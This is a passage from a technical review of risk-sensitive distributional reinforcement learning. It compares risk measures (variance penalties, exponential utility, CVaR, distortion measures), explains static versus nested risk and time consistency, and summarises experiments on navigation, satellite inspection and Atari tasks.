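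Moderate caution did better in a second task, where a simulated drone flew through cluttered rooms. IQN trained with a different CVaR level in each episode. The best fixed level was 0.5, at which 70 percent of flights succeeded and 6 percent ended in a collision. With DQN, 40 percent succeeded and 24 percent ended in a collision, but DQN also doesn't learn the distribution of returns, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of caution.

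Zhang and colleagues' method varies the weights on the quantiles during training and gradually returns them to equal. At test time, it scores each action by the lowest average of its quantiles that small changes to equal weights can produce. On the hard boat layouts, it succeeded in 86.7 percent of runs, compared with 73.3 percent for IQN. The same network reached 82.7 percent when it chose the action with the highest mean, so 9.4 points of the improvement came from training and 4 from caution at test time.

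## Objectives that penalise risk: variance, exponential utility, CVaR and distortion

An agent that has learned its return distributions still needs a risk measure to turn each one into a single score. Agents with different risk measures may all refuse the gamble in the running example but disagree when the stakes change. Much of the literature defines risk measures for costs rather than returns, so its formulas have the opposite signs.

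### Scoring the gamble

The mean–variance objective subtracts a multiple λ of the variance from the mean of the random return Z:

E[Z] − λ Var[Z]

The running gamble returns +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, so its mean is 7, its variance is 81 and its score is 7 − 81λ. The safe action scores 4 for every λ, so the agent refuses the gamble once λ exceeds 1/27, or about 0.037. With λ at 0.1, the gamble scores −1.1.

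An agent with exponential utility values a return w at 1 − exp(−βw) and maximises the expected value. The certainty equivalent converts that expected utility back into a sure return that the agent would like equally well:

−(1/β) ln E[exp(−βZ)]

With β at 0.1, the expectation inside the logarithm is 0.9 × e⁻¹ + 0.1 × e², or about 1.07, so the certainty equivalent is about −0.68. The agent refuses the gamble when β is above about 0.05. For small β, the certainty equivalent is approximately the mean minus β/2 times the variance. This approximation gives 6.60 at β = 0.01, where the exact figure is 6.56, but it gives 2.95 at β = 0.1, where the exact figure is about −0.68.

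CVaR at level α is the average return in the worst fraction α of outcomes. The worst fifth of the gamble's outcomes consists of the tenth that end at −20 and another tenth that end at +10, so CVaR at level 0.2 is −5. When α is at least 0.1, CVaR is 10 − 3/α, and the agent refuses the gamble when α is below 0.5.

CVaR can also take a form named after Rockafellar and Uryasev, which Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, give for costs. For returns it is

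CVaR = sup over b of { b − E[(b − Z)₊]/α }

where (b − Z)₊ is the amount by which the return falls short of b, or zero if it doesn't. With α at 0.2 and b between −20 and 10, only the loss falls short, and the expression equals b − 0.1(b + 20)/0.2, or 0.5b − 10. This rises to −5 at b = 10. Above 10 both outcomes fall short and the expression becomes 35 − 4b, which falls. The highest value is therefore −5, and the b that achieves it is the 0.2 quantile. This form is convenient for learning because the agent can average over sampled returns while it adjusts b, without first knowing where the tail begins.

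A distortion risk measure changes the probabilities before taking the mean. It replaces the probability p of getting a given return or less with g(p), where g is an increasing function with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. Rawat traces the idea to the economist Menahem Yaari (1987). In the gamble, the loss has probability 0.1. If g changes this to w, the score is 10 − 30w, and the agent refuses the gamble when w is above 0.2.

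CVaR is a distortion measure with g(p) = min(p/α, 1). At α = 0.2, g raises the probability 0.1 to 0.5, so CVaR is again 10 − 30 × 0.5 = −5.

Wang's measure uses g(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − η), where Φ is the cumulative probability under the standard bell curve. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) notes that a negative η makes the agent risk-averse and a positive one makes it risk-seeking. When η is −1, the probability of the loss becomes 0.39 and the gamble scores about −1.7.

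Dabney and colleagues proposed a power formula for IQN. With its parameter at −2, the score is the expected worst result of three independent tries. The chance of at least one loss in three tries is 0.271, so the gamble scores 1.9.

### Larger gains and larger losses

The next table shows how the scores change when the gain or the loss is ten times larger and the probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.1. It includes the 0.2 quantile, known in finance as value at risk.

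| Risk measure | +10 or −20 | +100 or −20 | +10 or −200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | 88 | −11 |
| Mean − 0.1 × variance | −1.1 | −41.6 | −407.9 |
| Exponential utility, β = 0.1 | −0.7 | 3.0 | −177.0 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | −5 | 40 | −95 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | −20 | −20 | −200 |
| Wang, η = −1 | −1.7 | 53.3 | −71.7 |
| Quantile at 0.2 | 10 | 100 | 10 |

The mean–variance score falls from −1.1 to −41.6 when the gain grows, although the larger gain leaves the agent no worse off in any case. The mean–variance objective is not monotone, meaning that it can prefer a return that is worse in every case. At λ = 0.1 the agent would rather have a sure 4 than a coin flip between 4 and 34, because the flip scores 19 − 22.5 = −3.5. For any λ above zero, a large enough bonus on a coin flip has this effect. Using the standard deviation instead doesn't fix the problem, because an agent that subtracts two standard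 deviations turns down a free chance at any bonus that pays out less than 80 percent of the time. Such an agent also has a reason to discard reward if doing so lowers the variance.

One fix is to penalise only deviations below the mean. Rigter lists this measure, the mean-semideviation, among those that avoid the problem. If the agent subtracts the square root of the average squared shortfall, the coin flip between 4 and 34 scores 8.4, which is higher than the sure 4. The running gamble scores −1.5, so the agent still refuses it.

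Exponential utility increases with return but never exceeds 1. At β = 0.1, a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 20 therefore has a certainty equivalent below 3.03, however large the gain in the other 90% of cases. The agent would choose a sure 4 over a 90% chance of gaining a million with a 10% chance of losing 20.

CVaR depends only on the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 0.1 the gamble scores −20 however large the gain from success. At α = 0.2 the gain affects the score only because successes make up half of the worst fifth of outcomes. Wang's measure gives some weight to every quantile, so a larger gain always raises the gamble's score.

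The quantile at 0.2 has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't change when the loss grows from 20 to 200. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) makes the same objection to chance constraints, which limit how often a cost may exceed a threshold. A chance constraint works well for a yes-or-no event such as a collision, but it doesn't depend on how far the cost exceeds the threshold.

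### Coherence

*Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) calls a risk measure coherent if it satisfies four axioms from finance: monotonicity, translation invariance (adding 5 to every outcome raises the score by 5), positive homogeneity (doubling every outcome doubles the score) and subadditivity (taking two risks together is never worse than the sum of the two taken separately).

| Risk measure | Monotone | Translation invariant | Positively homogeneous | Subadditive |
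|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean − λ × variance | no | yes | no | no |
| Exponential utility | yes | yes | no | no |
| Quantile | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Wang, η below 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The quantile fails as a risk measure when two independent copies of the gamble are combined. At level 0.15, each copy alone scores +10, because its loss has a probability of only 0.1. The pair produces at least one loss 19 percent of the time, so the 0.15 quantile of the sum is −10, far below 20, the sum of the separate scores. CVaR at the same level is −10 for each copy and −12 for the pair, rather than −20, because two losses rarely coincide. According to Majumdar and Pavone, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision changed its guidelines for measuring market risk from value at risk to CVaR in 2014.

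Majumdar and Pavone argue that robots should use coherent measures too. They imagine an agency that certifies robots and demands a deposit to cover each robot's possible costs. They think two further axioms are sensible for such an agency: tasks with the same distribution of costs should need the same deposit, and there should be no discount for combining risks that always rise and fall together. The measures that satisfy all six axioms are exactly the risk-averse distortion measures, along with the mean and the worst case. The worst case is CVaR as α approaches zero, and they point out that a self-driving car required to rule out any crash would have to stay in the garage.

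Positive homogeneity is the most debatable of these axioms. Majumdar and Pavone assume that all costs are in money and justify the axiom as a change of units. But it also applies when the stakes themselves grow, and a person can sensibly accept a bet of 20 and refuse the same bet at 20,000. Another axiom requires equal deposits for equal distributions, so these measures also miss unmeasured harm, as described earlier.

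### Changing the values or changing the probabilities

Exponential utility changes the values of the outcomes but not their probabilities. In the gamble at β = 0.1, the gain has a utility of 0.63 and the loss a utility of −6.39, so the loss counts about ten times as much as the gain although it is only twice as large. Distortion instead leaves the outcomes at +10 and −20 but increases the probability assigned to the loss.

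Exponential utility and CVaR differ when the stakes are small. If every return is a hundredth of its original size, the safe action gives 0.04 and the gamble has a mean of 0.07. Exponential utility is almost a straight line over this range, so at β = 0.1 the gamble's certainty equivalent is almost 0.07, and the agent accepts it. The small gamble's CVaR at level 0.2 is −0.05, so an agent using CVaR refuses it, as it did the original.

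This matters because engineers often rescale rewards to make training more stable. Rescaling doesn't change the choices of an agent that uses CVaR or another distortion measure, but an agent with exponential utility or a variance penalty can take more or less risk unless someone also rescales β or λ. With a variance penalty of λ = 0.03, for example, the gamble scores 4.57 and beats the safe action. If every return doubles, the gamble scores 4.28 and loses to the safe action, which scores 8.

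### A fixed margin for error in the model

CVaR is also the lowest expected return that the imaginary adversary described earlier can produce by multiplying the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. It therefore measures how badly the agent could do on average if its probabilities were wrong by up to that factor. At α = 0.2, the adversary can raise the probability of the loss fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, which lowers the mean to −5. At α = 1, it can't change any probabilities, so CVaR is the ordinary mean. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, describe 1/α as a budget for such changes.

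Chow and colleagues proved a version of the link between CVaR and model error for whole episodes. Their adversary can change the transition probabilities at every step, but the factors by which it multiplies them along any sequence of events must have a product of at most 1/α. If that limit is 5, it could make one bad step five times as likely, or two bad steps about 2.2 times as likely each. Chow and colleagues also proposed an algorithm for finding the best policy, but Godbout and Durand report that Hau and colleagues found a task in 2023 where it fails. The link still holds for each fixed policy.

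Suppose an agent believes that a new action has the same two outcomes as the gamble but a loss probability of 0.01. The action's CVaR at level 0.2 is then 8.5. This is a lower bound on its true expected return as long as the true loss probability is at most 0.05, five times the agent's estimate.

More data don't reduce this margin. After 10,000 plays of the running gamble, CVaR at level 0.2 still covers a rise in the loss probability from 0.1 to 0.5, whereas an agent that subtracts two standard errors has a penalty of only 0.18, which covers a rise to 0.106. If losses then became three times as common, the gamble's mean would drop to 1. The agent that subtracts standard errors would still be gambling when the change came, while the CVaR agent would already be taking the safe 4.

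The margin has several limits:

- An event to which the model gives zero probability stays at zero however large the factor is, as Godbout and Durand point out. The same applies to a rare disaster that the learned quantiles miss.
- Multiplying a very small probability by five leaves it very small. If the agent puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million and the true figure is one in a thousand, the error is far outside the budget.
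- A model that wrongly predicts a certain return gets no margin at all, because there is only one outcome to reweight.
- The agent pays for the margin even when its model is right. By refusing the gamble it gives up an average return of 3 every time.

Exponential utility has a similar interpretation, but its adversary is penalised for changing the probabilities instead of being held to a fixed limit. *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration* (Mirza, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) states this interpretation for an agent that minimises its long-run average cost. For a single return, the adversary chooses the altered probabilities to minimise the expected return under them plus 1/β times their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original probabilities, a measure of how far apart the two sets are. The certainty equivalent is the minimum value of this sum.

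In the gamble at β = 0.1, the adversary raises the probability of the loss to 0.69. This lowers the expected return to −10.72, but the divergence term adds back 10.04, which leaves −0.68. If the loss is 200, the adversary gains enough to make it almost certain, whereas CVaR at level 0.2 never gives it a probability above 0.5. Exponential utility therefore reacts more strongly than CVaR to extreme losses. Like CVaR, it ignores outcomes that have zero probability under the model, because its adversary cannot add them.

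Mirza and colleagues also proved that an agent can learn this objective from a single continuous run of experience. The number of samples it needs grows roughly as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as much data. The proof covers estimates stored in a table or computed as weighted sums of features, but not deep networks.

*Risk-Aware Robotics* notes that every coherent risk measure is the worst expected return over some set of probability models. Choosing a coherent measure therefore means choosing which errors in the model the agent should guard against.

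### Inspecting satellites

*Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Abdin, 2026) tested a variance penalty in a simulation where dangers occurred by chance with known odds. A spacecraft has 25 days to inspect five targets in low Earth orbit. It starts at one of them and usually can't reach all the others. Each target has a value between 1 and 4, and at any time up to two uninspected targets are in a high-risk state. Inspecting a high-risk target earns its value plus 2.5 with probability 0.85, but loses 8 with probability 0.15. For a target worth 2.5, the average is 3.05 rather than 2.5, so an agent that maximises the mean prefers the risk.

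The agent learned 200 quantiles per action with QR-DQN and scored each action by the mean minus λ times the variance. Abdin trained three copies at each setting and tested them on the same 4,000 missions. The baselines were a random choice among the reachable targets and a risk-neutral agent (λ = 0). A mission counts as a loss if its total return is below zero.

| Policy | Mean return | Variance | Missions lost | Targets inspected |
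|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 7.01 | 34.0 | 13.1% | 2.47 |
| Risk-neutral | 8.96 | 42.3 | 12.9% | 2.99 |
| λ = 0.1 | 7.84 | 28.7 | 10.0% | 2.77 |
| λ = 0.3 | 6.66 | 20.2 | 7.5% | 2.52 |

The agent with λ at 0.3 lost about 40 percent fewer missions than the risk-neutral agent, and its mean return was about a quarter lower. Its worst result in 12,000 test runs was −14.8, compared with −22.6 for the risk-neutral agent. It earned slightly less on average than random choice but lost little more than half as many missions.

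The problem was small enough for Abdin to check every possible order of visits and calculate the highest mean return available at each level of variance. The learned policies reached 94 to 96 percent of that maximum. They also lost fewer missions than the calculated policies with similar variance. The most cautious agent lost 7.5 percent of its missions, while the calculated policy at that level of variance lost 11.6 percent. Abdin suggests that the calculated policies lost more because they also reduced differences between easy and hard missions, while the agent penalised only the variance still ahead in its current mission, most of which came from risky inspections.

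The variance penalty worked in this task because large deviations mostly meant failures. But the most cautious setting, λ = 0.3, still violates monotonicity. Considered on its own, a high-risk inspection scores about −3.3 if the target is worth 1 and about −3.7 if it is worth 4. The agent therefore ranks the second inspection lower, even though it has the same chance of failure, the same loss and a larger gain. This does not happen at λ = 0.1.

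The rules also required the agent to continue as long as it could reach another target, so it could not avoid risk by doing nothing. The cautious agents still inspected fewer targets than the risk-neutral one, presumably because they chose longer transfers that used more of the available time. The figures show that the penalty can control risk, but not how much it would help a real mission, because the simulation simplified both the orbits and the risks.

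### Navigating among hidden hazards

The boat and drone experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest a different trade-off for safety. Their method guards against small changes to the quantile weights, defined as those whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal weights stays within a set radius. They compared it with DQN, IQN at fixed CVaR levels, and two versions of IQN that adjust the CVaR level during the run, one according to the distance to the nearest obstacle and the other according to the spread of the lower tail.

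On the hard boat layouts, the new method had collisions in 13.3 percent of runs, compared with 33.3 percent for DQN. Its average reward was 58.6, compared with 35.2 for DQN and 48.0 for IQN maximising the mean. The better of the two adjustable versions of IQN averaged 45.9, and IQN with CVaR fixed at level 0.25 averaged −92.7. The new method reduced collisions without lowering average reward, probably because a boat that crashes also fails to reach its goal. In the inspection task, the risky choice was better on average, so avoiding it meant a worse average result.

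The method is also much less cautious than one might expect from its worst-case score. Zhang and colleagues used separate validation runs to choose a radius of 0.005 for the boat and 0.0001 for the drone. In the running gamble, the boat's radius raises the probability of the loss only from 0.10 to 0.13 and gives a score of 6.1, so the agent would gamble. The drone's radius barely changes the probability.

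The evidence that caution itself helped is weak. When the same network maximised the mean, the boat collided in 18.0 percent of hard runs and averaged a reward of 55.6. Results varied enough between test sets that the ranges for this version and the cautious one overlapped. The drone succeeded in 84.3 percent of flights with the cautious score and 84.0 percent without it. It collided in 7.0 percent of flights, slightly more than with IQN at its best fixed CVaR level, though IQN succeeded less often.

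Errors in learning can also matter more than the choice of risk measure. Rawat trained IQN to manage a simulated inventory with occasional surges in demand, and compared choosing orders by the mean with choosing them by CVaR at level 0.05. The average return in the worst 5% of episodes was −57.5 with the mean and −55.3 with CVaR. An exact solution that used no learning and no risk penalty did better than both, at −51.5.

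## Risk judged over the whole episode or at every step

Static risk applies a risk measure once, to the return of the whole episode. Nested risk, also called dynamic or iterated risk, applies it at every step to the value of what follows. The two are equivalent for an agent that maximises the mean, because an average of averages is the overall average, but with CVaR they can give very different results.

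### A hundred coin tosses

Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin 100 times and earns 1 for every head. The mean return is 50. Static CVaR at level 0.5 is the average of the worst half of the possible totals. It is about 46, close to the mean, because good and bad luck largely cancel out over 100 tosses.

Nested CVaR works backwards from the last toss. The worst half of that toss is a tail, so its score is 0. Adding that score to the reward from the 99th toss gives either 0 or 1, and the worst half is again 0. Repeating this back to the first toss gives the whole episode a score of 0, which is the return from 100 tails in a row, an outcome with a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰.

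Nested CVaR applies a separate penalty to each toss, so its total penalty over n tosses is 0.5n, while the static penalty is only about 0.4√n. With 10,000 tosses, the mean is 5,000, static CVaR is about 4,960 and nested CVaR is still 0. Even at the mild level of 0.9, nested CVaR of 100 tosses is 44.4, which is lower than static CVaR at level 0.5.

Under static CVaR, the imaginary adversary from the previous section can multiply the probability of a course of events by at most 1/α over the whole episode. Under nested CVaR, that limit applies to each step separately, so over T steps the adversary can multiply the probability by up to 1/αᵀ. For the coin at level 0.5, the limit is a factor of 2 under static CVaR and 2¹⁰⁰ under nested CVaR.

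### A plan that the agent abandons

The advantage of nested risk is time consistency, which means that the plan that looks best at the start still looks best at every later point. Static CVaR can lack this property, as Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, show with a small decision tree. The agent starts at A and uses CVaR at level 0.1:

- At A, going left returns −4 for certain. Going right returns 2 with probability 0.9 and leads to B with probability 0.1.
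- At B, going right returns 0 for certain. Going left returns 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

The worst tenth of outcomes from going right at A is exactly the tenth that passes through B. Static CVaR is therefore the average return at B, which is 0.7 for going left there and 0 for going right. The best plan is to go right at A and, if that leads to B, to go left. But an agent that recalculates CVaR at level 0.1 when it reaches B scores left at −2 and right at 0, so it drops its plan and goes right, although it has learned nothing new about the odds.

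In *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea (2022) use the same tree with costs in place of returns. They also restate a general theorem that, under mild conditions, a rule that scores only future outcomes is time-consistent if and only if it has the nested form. In the tree, an agent using a nested rule plans from the start to go right at B, and does so.

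Gagne and Dayan then add a remote danger to show how this consistency can be a drawback. Whatever the agent does at B, it now has a one-in-ten chance of reaching a further state, then a one-in-ten chance of reaching another, and then a one-in-ten chance of losing 5. From A, the probability of this loss is one in 10,000. Nested CVaR at level 0.1 multiplies that probability by 10 at each of four steps, so it treats the loss as certain. The agent accepts the sure −4 to avoid it, although going right would have returned 2 nine times in ten.

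### Choosing by CVaR at every state

At each state, many distributional agents pick the action whose learned distribution of future returns has the best CVaR. The risk-averse IQN agents in the Atari and boat experiments worked this way. In the tree with the remote danger, such an agent goes right at A and right again at B. The best static plan is to go right and then left, and the best nested plan is to go left at A, so the agent optimises neither static nor nested risk. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, credit Lim and Malik (2022) with showing that this is true of distributional methods in general.

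The agent can lose a great deal this way. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* gives an example in which the agent makes the same decision twice. One action loses 5 for certain, and the other earns 100 with probability 0.9 and loses 10 with probability 0.1. Judging the second decision on its own by CVaR at level 0.1, the agent chooses the sure loss of 5, because the risky action has a CVaR of −10. Given that choice, it also chooses the sure loss at the first decision, and ends with −10. Taking the risky action both times would give a CVaR of 79 for the whole episode, because both actions lose in only 1 of 100 episodes on average.

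The same paper proves that an agent that keeps updating its estimates in this way is not guaranteed to reach the best whole-episode score unless its risk measure is essentially the mean. Its remedy is to let the policy depend on everything that has happened in the episode. This works for any distortion risk measure, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with episode length.

### Adding the reward gathered so far

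An agent optimizing CVaR needs only one number from its history. Muni and colleagues credit this discovery to Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott, who published it in 2011. The result starts from the previous section's formula for CVaR, which is the highest value, over all thresholds b, of b minus 1/α times the expected shortfall below b.

If b is fixed, the best policy has the smallest expected shortfall below b. This is an ordinary expected value, so standard methods can minimise it if the state includes the amount still needed to reach b. Bäuerle and Ott therefore add this amount, c, to the state. It starts at b and becomes (c − r)/γ after a reward r. Dividing by γ accounts for the discount on next-step rewards. The agent solves this problem for all values of c together and then picks the starting b with the highest overall score.

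In the first version of the tree, the best b is 1. An agent that still uses this threshold when it reaches B has an expected shortfall of 0.3 if it goes left and 1 if it goes right, so it keeps to its plan. It would change its mind only if it chose a new b on arrival. (Whether an agent that could rewrite its own preferences would keep the old threshold is a separate question.)

### How caution changes within an episode

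A static CVaR agent counts every unit of return below the threshold b equally and ignores every unit above it, so it is cautious only while its possible outcomes fall on both sides of b. If it is certain to finish no higher than b, minimising the shortfall is the same as maximising the mean, so it acts risk-neutrally. If it is certain to finish at b or higher, its shortfall is zero whatever it does, so it is indifferent to further gains.

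Both things happen in the example with two decisions, where the best b is 90. If the agent takes the risky action first and loses 10, it is 100 short of b. The most it can still earn is 100, so it takes the risky action again for its higher mean. If it wins 100 instead, it is 10 ahead and neither action can take it below b, so it is indifferent between a sure loss of 5 and a gamble with a mean of 89.

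The running gamble shows where the changes occur. Suppose the last decision of an undiscounted episode is between the sure 4 and the gamble for +10 or −20:

| Position before the last decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| 20 or more ahead of b | indifferent |
| less than 20 ahead, or up to 6.7 short | the sure 4 |
| more than 6.7 short | the gamble |

The agent makes these choices even if it has known the odds for a million episodes. Its caution outlasts learning, but it depends on how the current episode has gone, which is awkward for safety. An agent that has already done serious damage may be so far below b that it considers the risk of more damage only insofar as it lowers its average return. One that is far ahead has no reason to avoid a loss that would still leave it above b. A designer could break such ties in favour of the higher mean, but the agent would then accept any risk that could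 not take it below b.

Discounting pushes the agent out of the cautious range. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.9, so no future return can exceed 10. If an agent starts 1 short of b and earns nothing for 22 steps, c grows by a factor of 1/0.9 at each step, leaving the agent more than 10 short. It can no longer reach b, so it becomes risk-neutral. In a long enough episode, every static CVaR agent becomes either risk-neutral or indifferent, unless its return lands exactly on b.

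A nested agent doesn't have this problem, because its preferences at a given state don't depend on past rewards. It refuses the running gamble at level 0.2 whether it is ahead or behind. Gagne and Dayan compare the approaches in a grid with lava along the bottom. The reward is 3 for leaving on the right, −2 for leaving on the left, and −15 for falling into the lava. The agent sometimes slips downwards, twice as often when it moves right. At level 0.18, the nested agent gives up at once and leaves on the left. An agent that applies CVaR afresh at every state sets off to the right but turns back once it has slipped. The static agent heads right wherever it is, even in the row just above the lava, although it would give up immediately if it had started there.

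### Why tracking the risk level fails

The missing amount can be any number, so it is awkward to store in a table. Chow and colleagues proposed in 2015 to add the current risk level to the state instead, since it always lies between 0 and 1. In the tree, the agent would start at level 0.1 and move to level 1 on reaching B, where it would choose actions by their mean outcome. Many later papers adopted the idea, and several claimed that it finds the best policy if the grid of risk levels is fine enough.

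The dynamic programming decomposition of CVaR gives the right value for a fixed policy. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) prove in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that it can fail when the agent uses it to choose a policy, however fine the grid of risk levels.

In their counterexample, the CVaR level is 0.5 and the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. The second state always returns 10. In the first, a safe action returns 0, and a risky one returns 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. With the safe action, the worst half of episodes all return 0, so CVaR is 0. With the risky action, the worst half is made up of the 20% of episodes that return −50 and another 30% that return 10, so CVaR is −14. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the method computes 4.

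The difference comes from whether the adversary or the agent chooses first. A real agent commits to a policy, and the adversary then chooses how much weight to put on each starting state. Against the safe action it puts all the weight on the first state, and against the risky action it puts a weight of 0.4 on that state. In the faulty calculation, the adversary chooses the weights first and the agent picks the best action against them. The adversary's best choice is then a weight of 0.6 on the first state, which gives both actions a score of 4. Because the actions tie, an agent that relied on the calculation might take the risky one and get a CVaR of −14 instead of the predicted 4.

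Errors of this kind always make a policy look safer than it is, because moving second can only help the agent. Hau and colleagues say these errors also affect the Bayesian method of Rigter and colleagues, which the taxi example illustrated. Its objective still combines ignorance and chance as described, but the algorithm may not find the best policy for it. Gagne and Dayan also used Chow and colleagues' method to calculate the static agent's route through the grid, so that route illustrates the idea but may not be optimal.

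A similar method for entropic value at risk, a coherent measure built from exponential utility, gives wrong answers even for a fixed policy. For quantiles, however, Hau and colleagues prove that a version of the method finds the best policy. A quantile can be written as a maximum over risk levels rather than a minimum, and the agent is also maximizing when it chooses a policy, so the order of the two steps doesn't matter. Bäuerle and Ott's method is also unaffected.

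### Exponential utility and the discount factor

Without discounting, exponential utility needs no extra memory. If the agent has already gathered w and will gather Z more, then

exp(−β(w + Z)) = exp(−βw) × exp(−βZ)

The past contributes the same positive factor to every option, so it can't change which one is best. Static and nested evaluation also agree. At β = 0.1, the certainty equivalent is 0.4875 for one coin toss and 48.75 for 100, whether the agent evaluates the tosses together or one by one. The penalty still grows in proportion to the number of tosses, but it is small for a modest β.

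*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) reports a result by Marthe and colleagues that, in undiscounted tasks of finite length, the mean and exponential utility are essentially the only objectives that step-by-step planning can optimise from the ordinary state alone.

Discounting changes this because an outcome t steps away enters the return multiplied by γᵗ. Inside the exponential, this is equivalent to replacing β with βγᵗ, so the agent becomes less risk-averse as the episode goes on. With β at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, it refuses the running gamble at the start but accepts it seven steps later, when its effective β has fallen to 0.048. The agent can plan for this change from the start, but it has to keep track of the time step. If it used the original β at every step, it would refuse later gambles that it had planned to accept.

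*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) proves that this fading is general. If rewards are bounded and the discount weights shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, an agent with a smooth, strictly increasing utility function ranks late actions almost as a risk-neutral agent would. For exponential utility, the paper also proves that switching to a risk-neutral policy lowers the agent's certainty equivalent by at most βΔ²D²/8, where Δ is the range of possible rewards and D is the sum of the discount weights from the switch onwards. With β at 0.1, γ at 0.9 and rewards between −20 and 10, switching after 50 steps lowers it by at most 0.03.

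This agent's caution also remains after learning, and it returns in full at the start of the next episode. But a system that runs for a long time in a single discounted episode would be almost risk-neutral for most of that time, because a disaster on day 100, judged from the start, is discounted too heavily to matter much.

### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

Pires and colleagues extended Bäuerle and Ott's idea to agents that learn whole return distributions. They add a number called the stock to the state. For CVaR, the stock is the missing amount with its sign reversed. They prove that with this addition, repeated distributional backups approach the best achievable score for a broad class of objectives, with an error that shrinks in proportion to γⁿ over n sweeps. Searching a grid of starting stocks then solves the CVaR problem to any desired accuracy. In discounted tasks, the proof requires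 that multiplying all outcomes by γ never changes which one the agent prefers, which rules out exponential utility.

Their agent, DηN, is QR-DQN with the stock as an additional input. They trained 30 copies in a small grid with a safe exit worth 1 and a risky exit worth 3, which was next to cells that gave a penalty of 2 half the time. The same trained agent could act at any CVaR level, because changing the level only changes its starting stock. At low levels it took the safe exit, and as the level rose it headed for the risky exit more often.

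In some episodes the agent got a return of 0, which is worse than the safe exit at any CVaR level. Estimation errors had made all its actions look equally good, so it moved at random, and discounting then moved it further and further from its threshold. A static CVaR agent can therefore become indifferent between actions, and do badly as a result, even when it has not actually secured b.

The same design also worked on the Atari game Pong, using screen images as input, where the goal was to finish with a chosen discounted score. Agents aiming for 2 averaged 1.90 and agents aiming for −4 averaged −3.97, but those aiming for 4 averaged only 2.26. Pires and colleagues had to shorten the episodes from 30 minutes to 25 seconds because later points hardly affected the discounted score. The experiment shows that an agent can use the stock to steer its return in a more complex task, but did not test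 caution.

Another weakness of Bäuerle and Ott's version is that the agent gets no feedback until the end of the episode, when it learns its shortfall. Worse, if the agent's estimates start at zero, as they often do, the update leaves them at zero forever. Muni and colleagues fixed this by giving the agent a reward at each step equal to the reduction in its shortfall. An agent that is 3 short and gains 10 gets a reward of 3, and one that is 5 ahead and loses 20 gets −15. Over an episode, the discounted rewards add up to the total reduction in the shortfall, so the best policy stays the same.

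With these payments, each update shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ, whatever bounded guess the agent starts from. Muni and colleagues also prove that a form of Q-learning converges if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Rounding the missing amount to a grid with spacing Δ lowers the CVaR by at most γΔ/((1 − γ)α). This bound is 90 times the spacing when γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, so a strongly cautious agent needs a fine grid.

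They tested the method on a simulated robot that receives a penalty of 1 per step and 10 for entering a crater, and that sometimes slips in the wrong direction. One training run produced policies for every CVaR level from 0.01 to 1. As the level fell, the robot switched to a longer route and entered fewer craters, and at low levels its CVaR was better than that of a risk-neutral robot. Q-learning closely matched the solution calculated from the known probabilities, except at levels between 0.5 and 0.6, where the preferred route changes. All the experiments used tables, so they don't show how well the method would work with a neural network.

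Moghimi and colleagues removed the requirement that the discount factor be constant. Their agent can discount with any weights that never increase over time, and its state includes the time as well as the stock. For episodes of known length, they prove that planning backwards from the end gives the best policy, including for exponential utility and mean–variance objectives.

In a small grid with six possible targets, the calculated best choice depended on both risk aversion and discounting. With a constant discount factor γ of 0.8, the best target changed from the second-nearest to the third-nearest and then the fourth-nearest as risk aversion rose. With hyperbolic weights of 1/(1 + t), which fall quickly at first and slowly later, it changed from the nearest to the fifth-nearest and then the sixth-nearest. A risk-averse agent will wait for a distant, safer payoff only if its discounting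 gives that payoff enough weight.

They also compared two agents with hyperbolic discounting on 50 Atari games. One followed a plan made from the start of the episode, and the other restarted its discounting at every step. The consistent agent scored higher in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18 percent. This suggests that inconsistency can lower scores in large tasks. But the agents differed in how they treated time, not in how much risk they would accept, so the comparison doesn't show how much a risk-averse agent would gain from being consistent.

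## Separating return noise from parameter uncertainty in deep networks

A risk measure acts on the return distribution the agent has learned. If the agent has plenty of data on an action, the spread of the learned distribution is close to the real spread of returns. But a deep network also outputs distributions for situations that were rare or absent in its data, and their spread can come from that lack of data. An agent that penalises this spread may seem to be avoiding variable returns when it is partly avoiding unfamiliar situations, and that part of its caution can fade as the agent gathers more data.

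### The spread of a single network

The safe action in the running example always returns 4. If a network outputs three quantiles for this action, their values before training depend on its random initial weights. They might be −3, 3 and 12, which have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 6.2. An agent that subtracts half a standard deviation from the mean would score this riskless action at 0.9. With training, each return of 4 pulls the outputs towards 4, and the spread disappears.

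A network can also make the opposite error. If it was trained mostly on safe actions, it may predict too narrow a return distribution for an unfamiliar risky action because it generalises from the safe ones.

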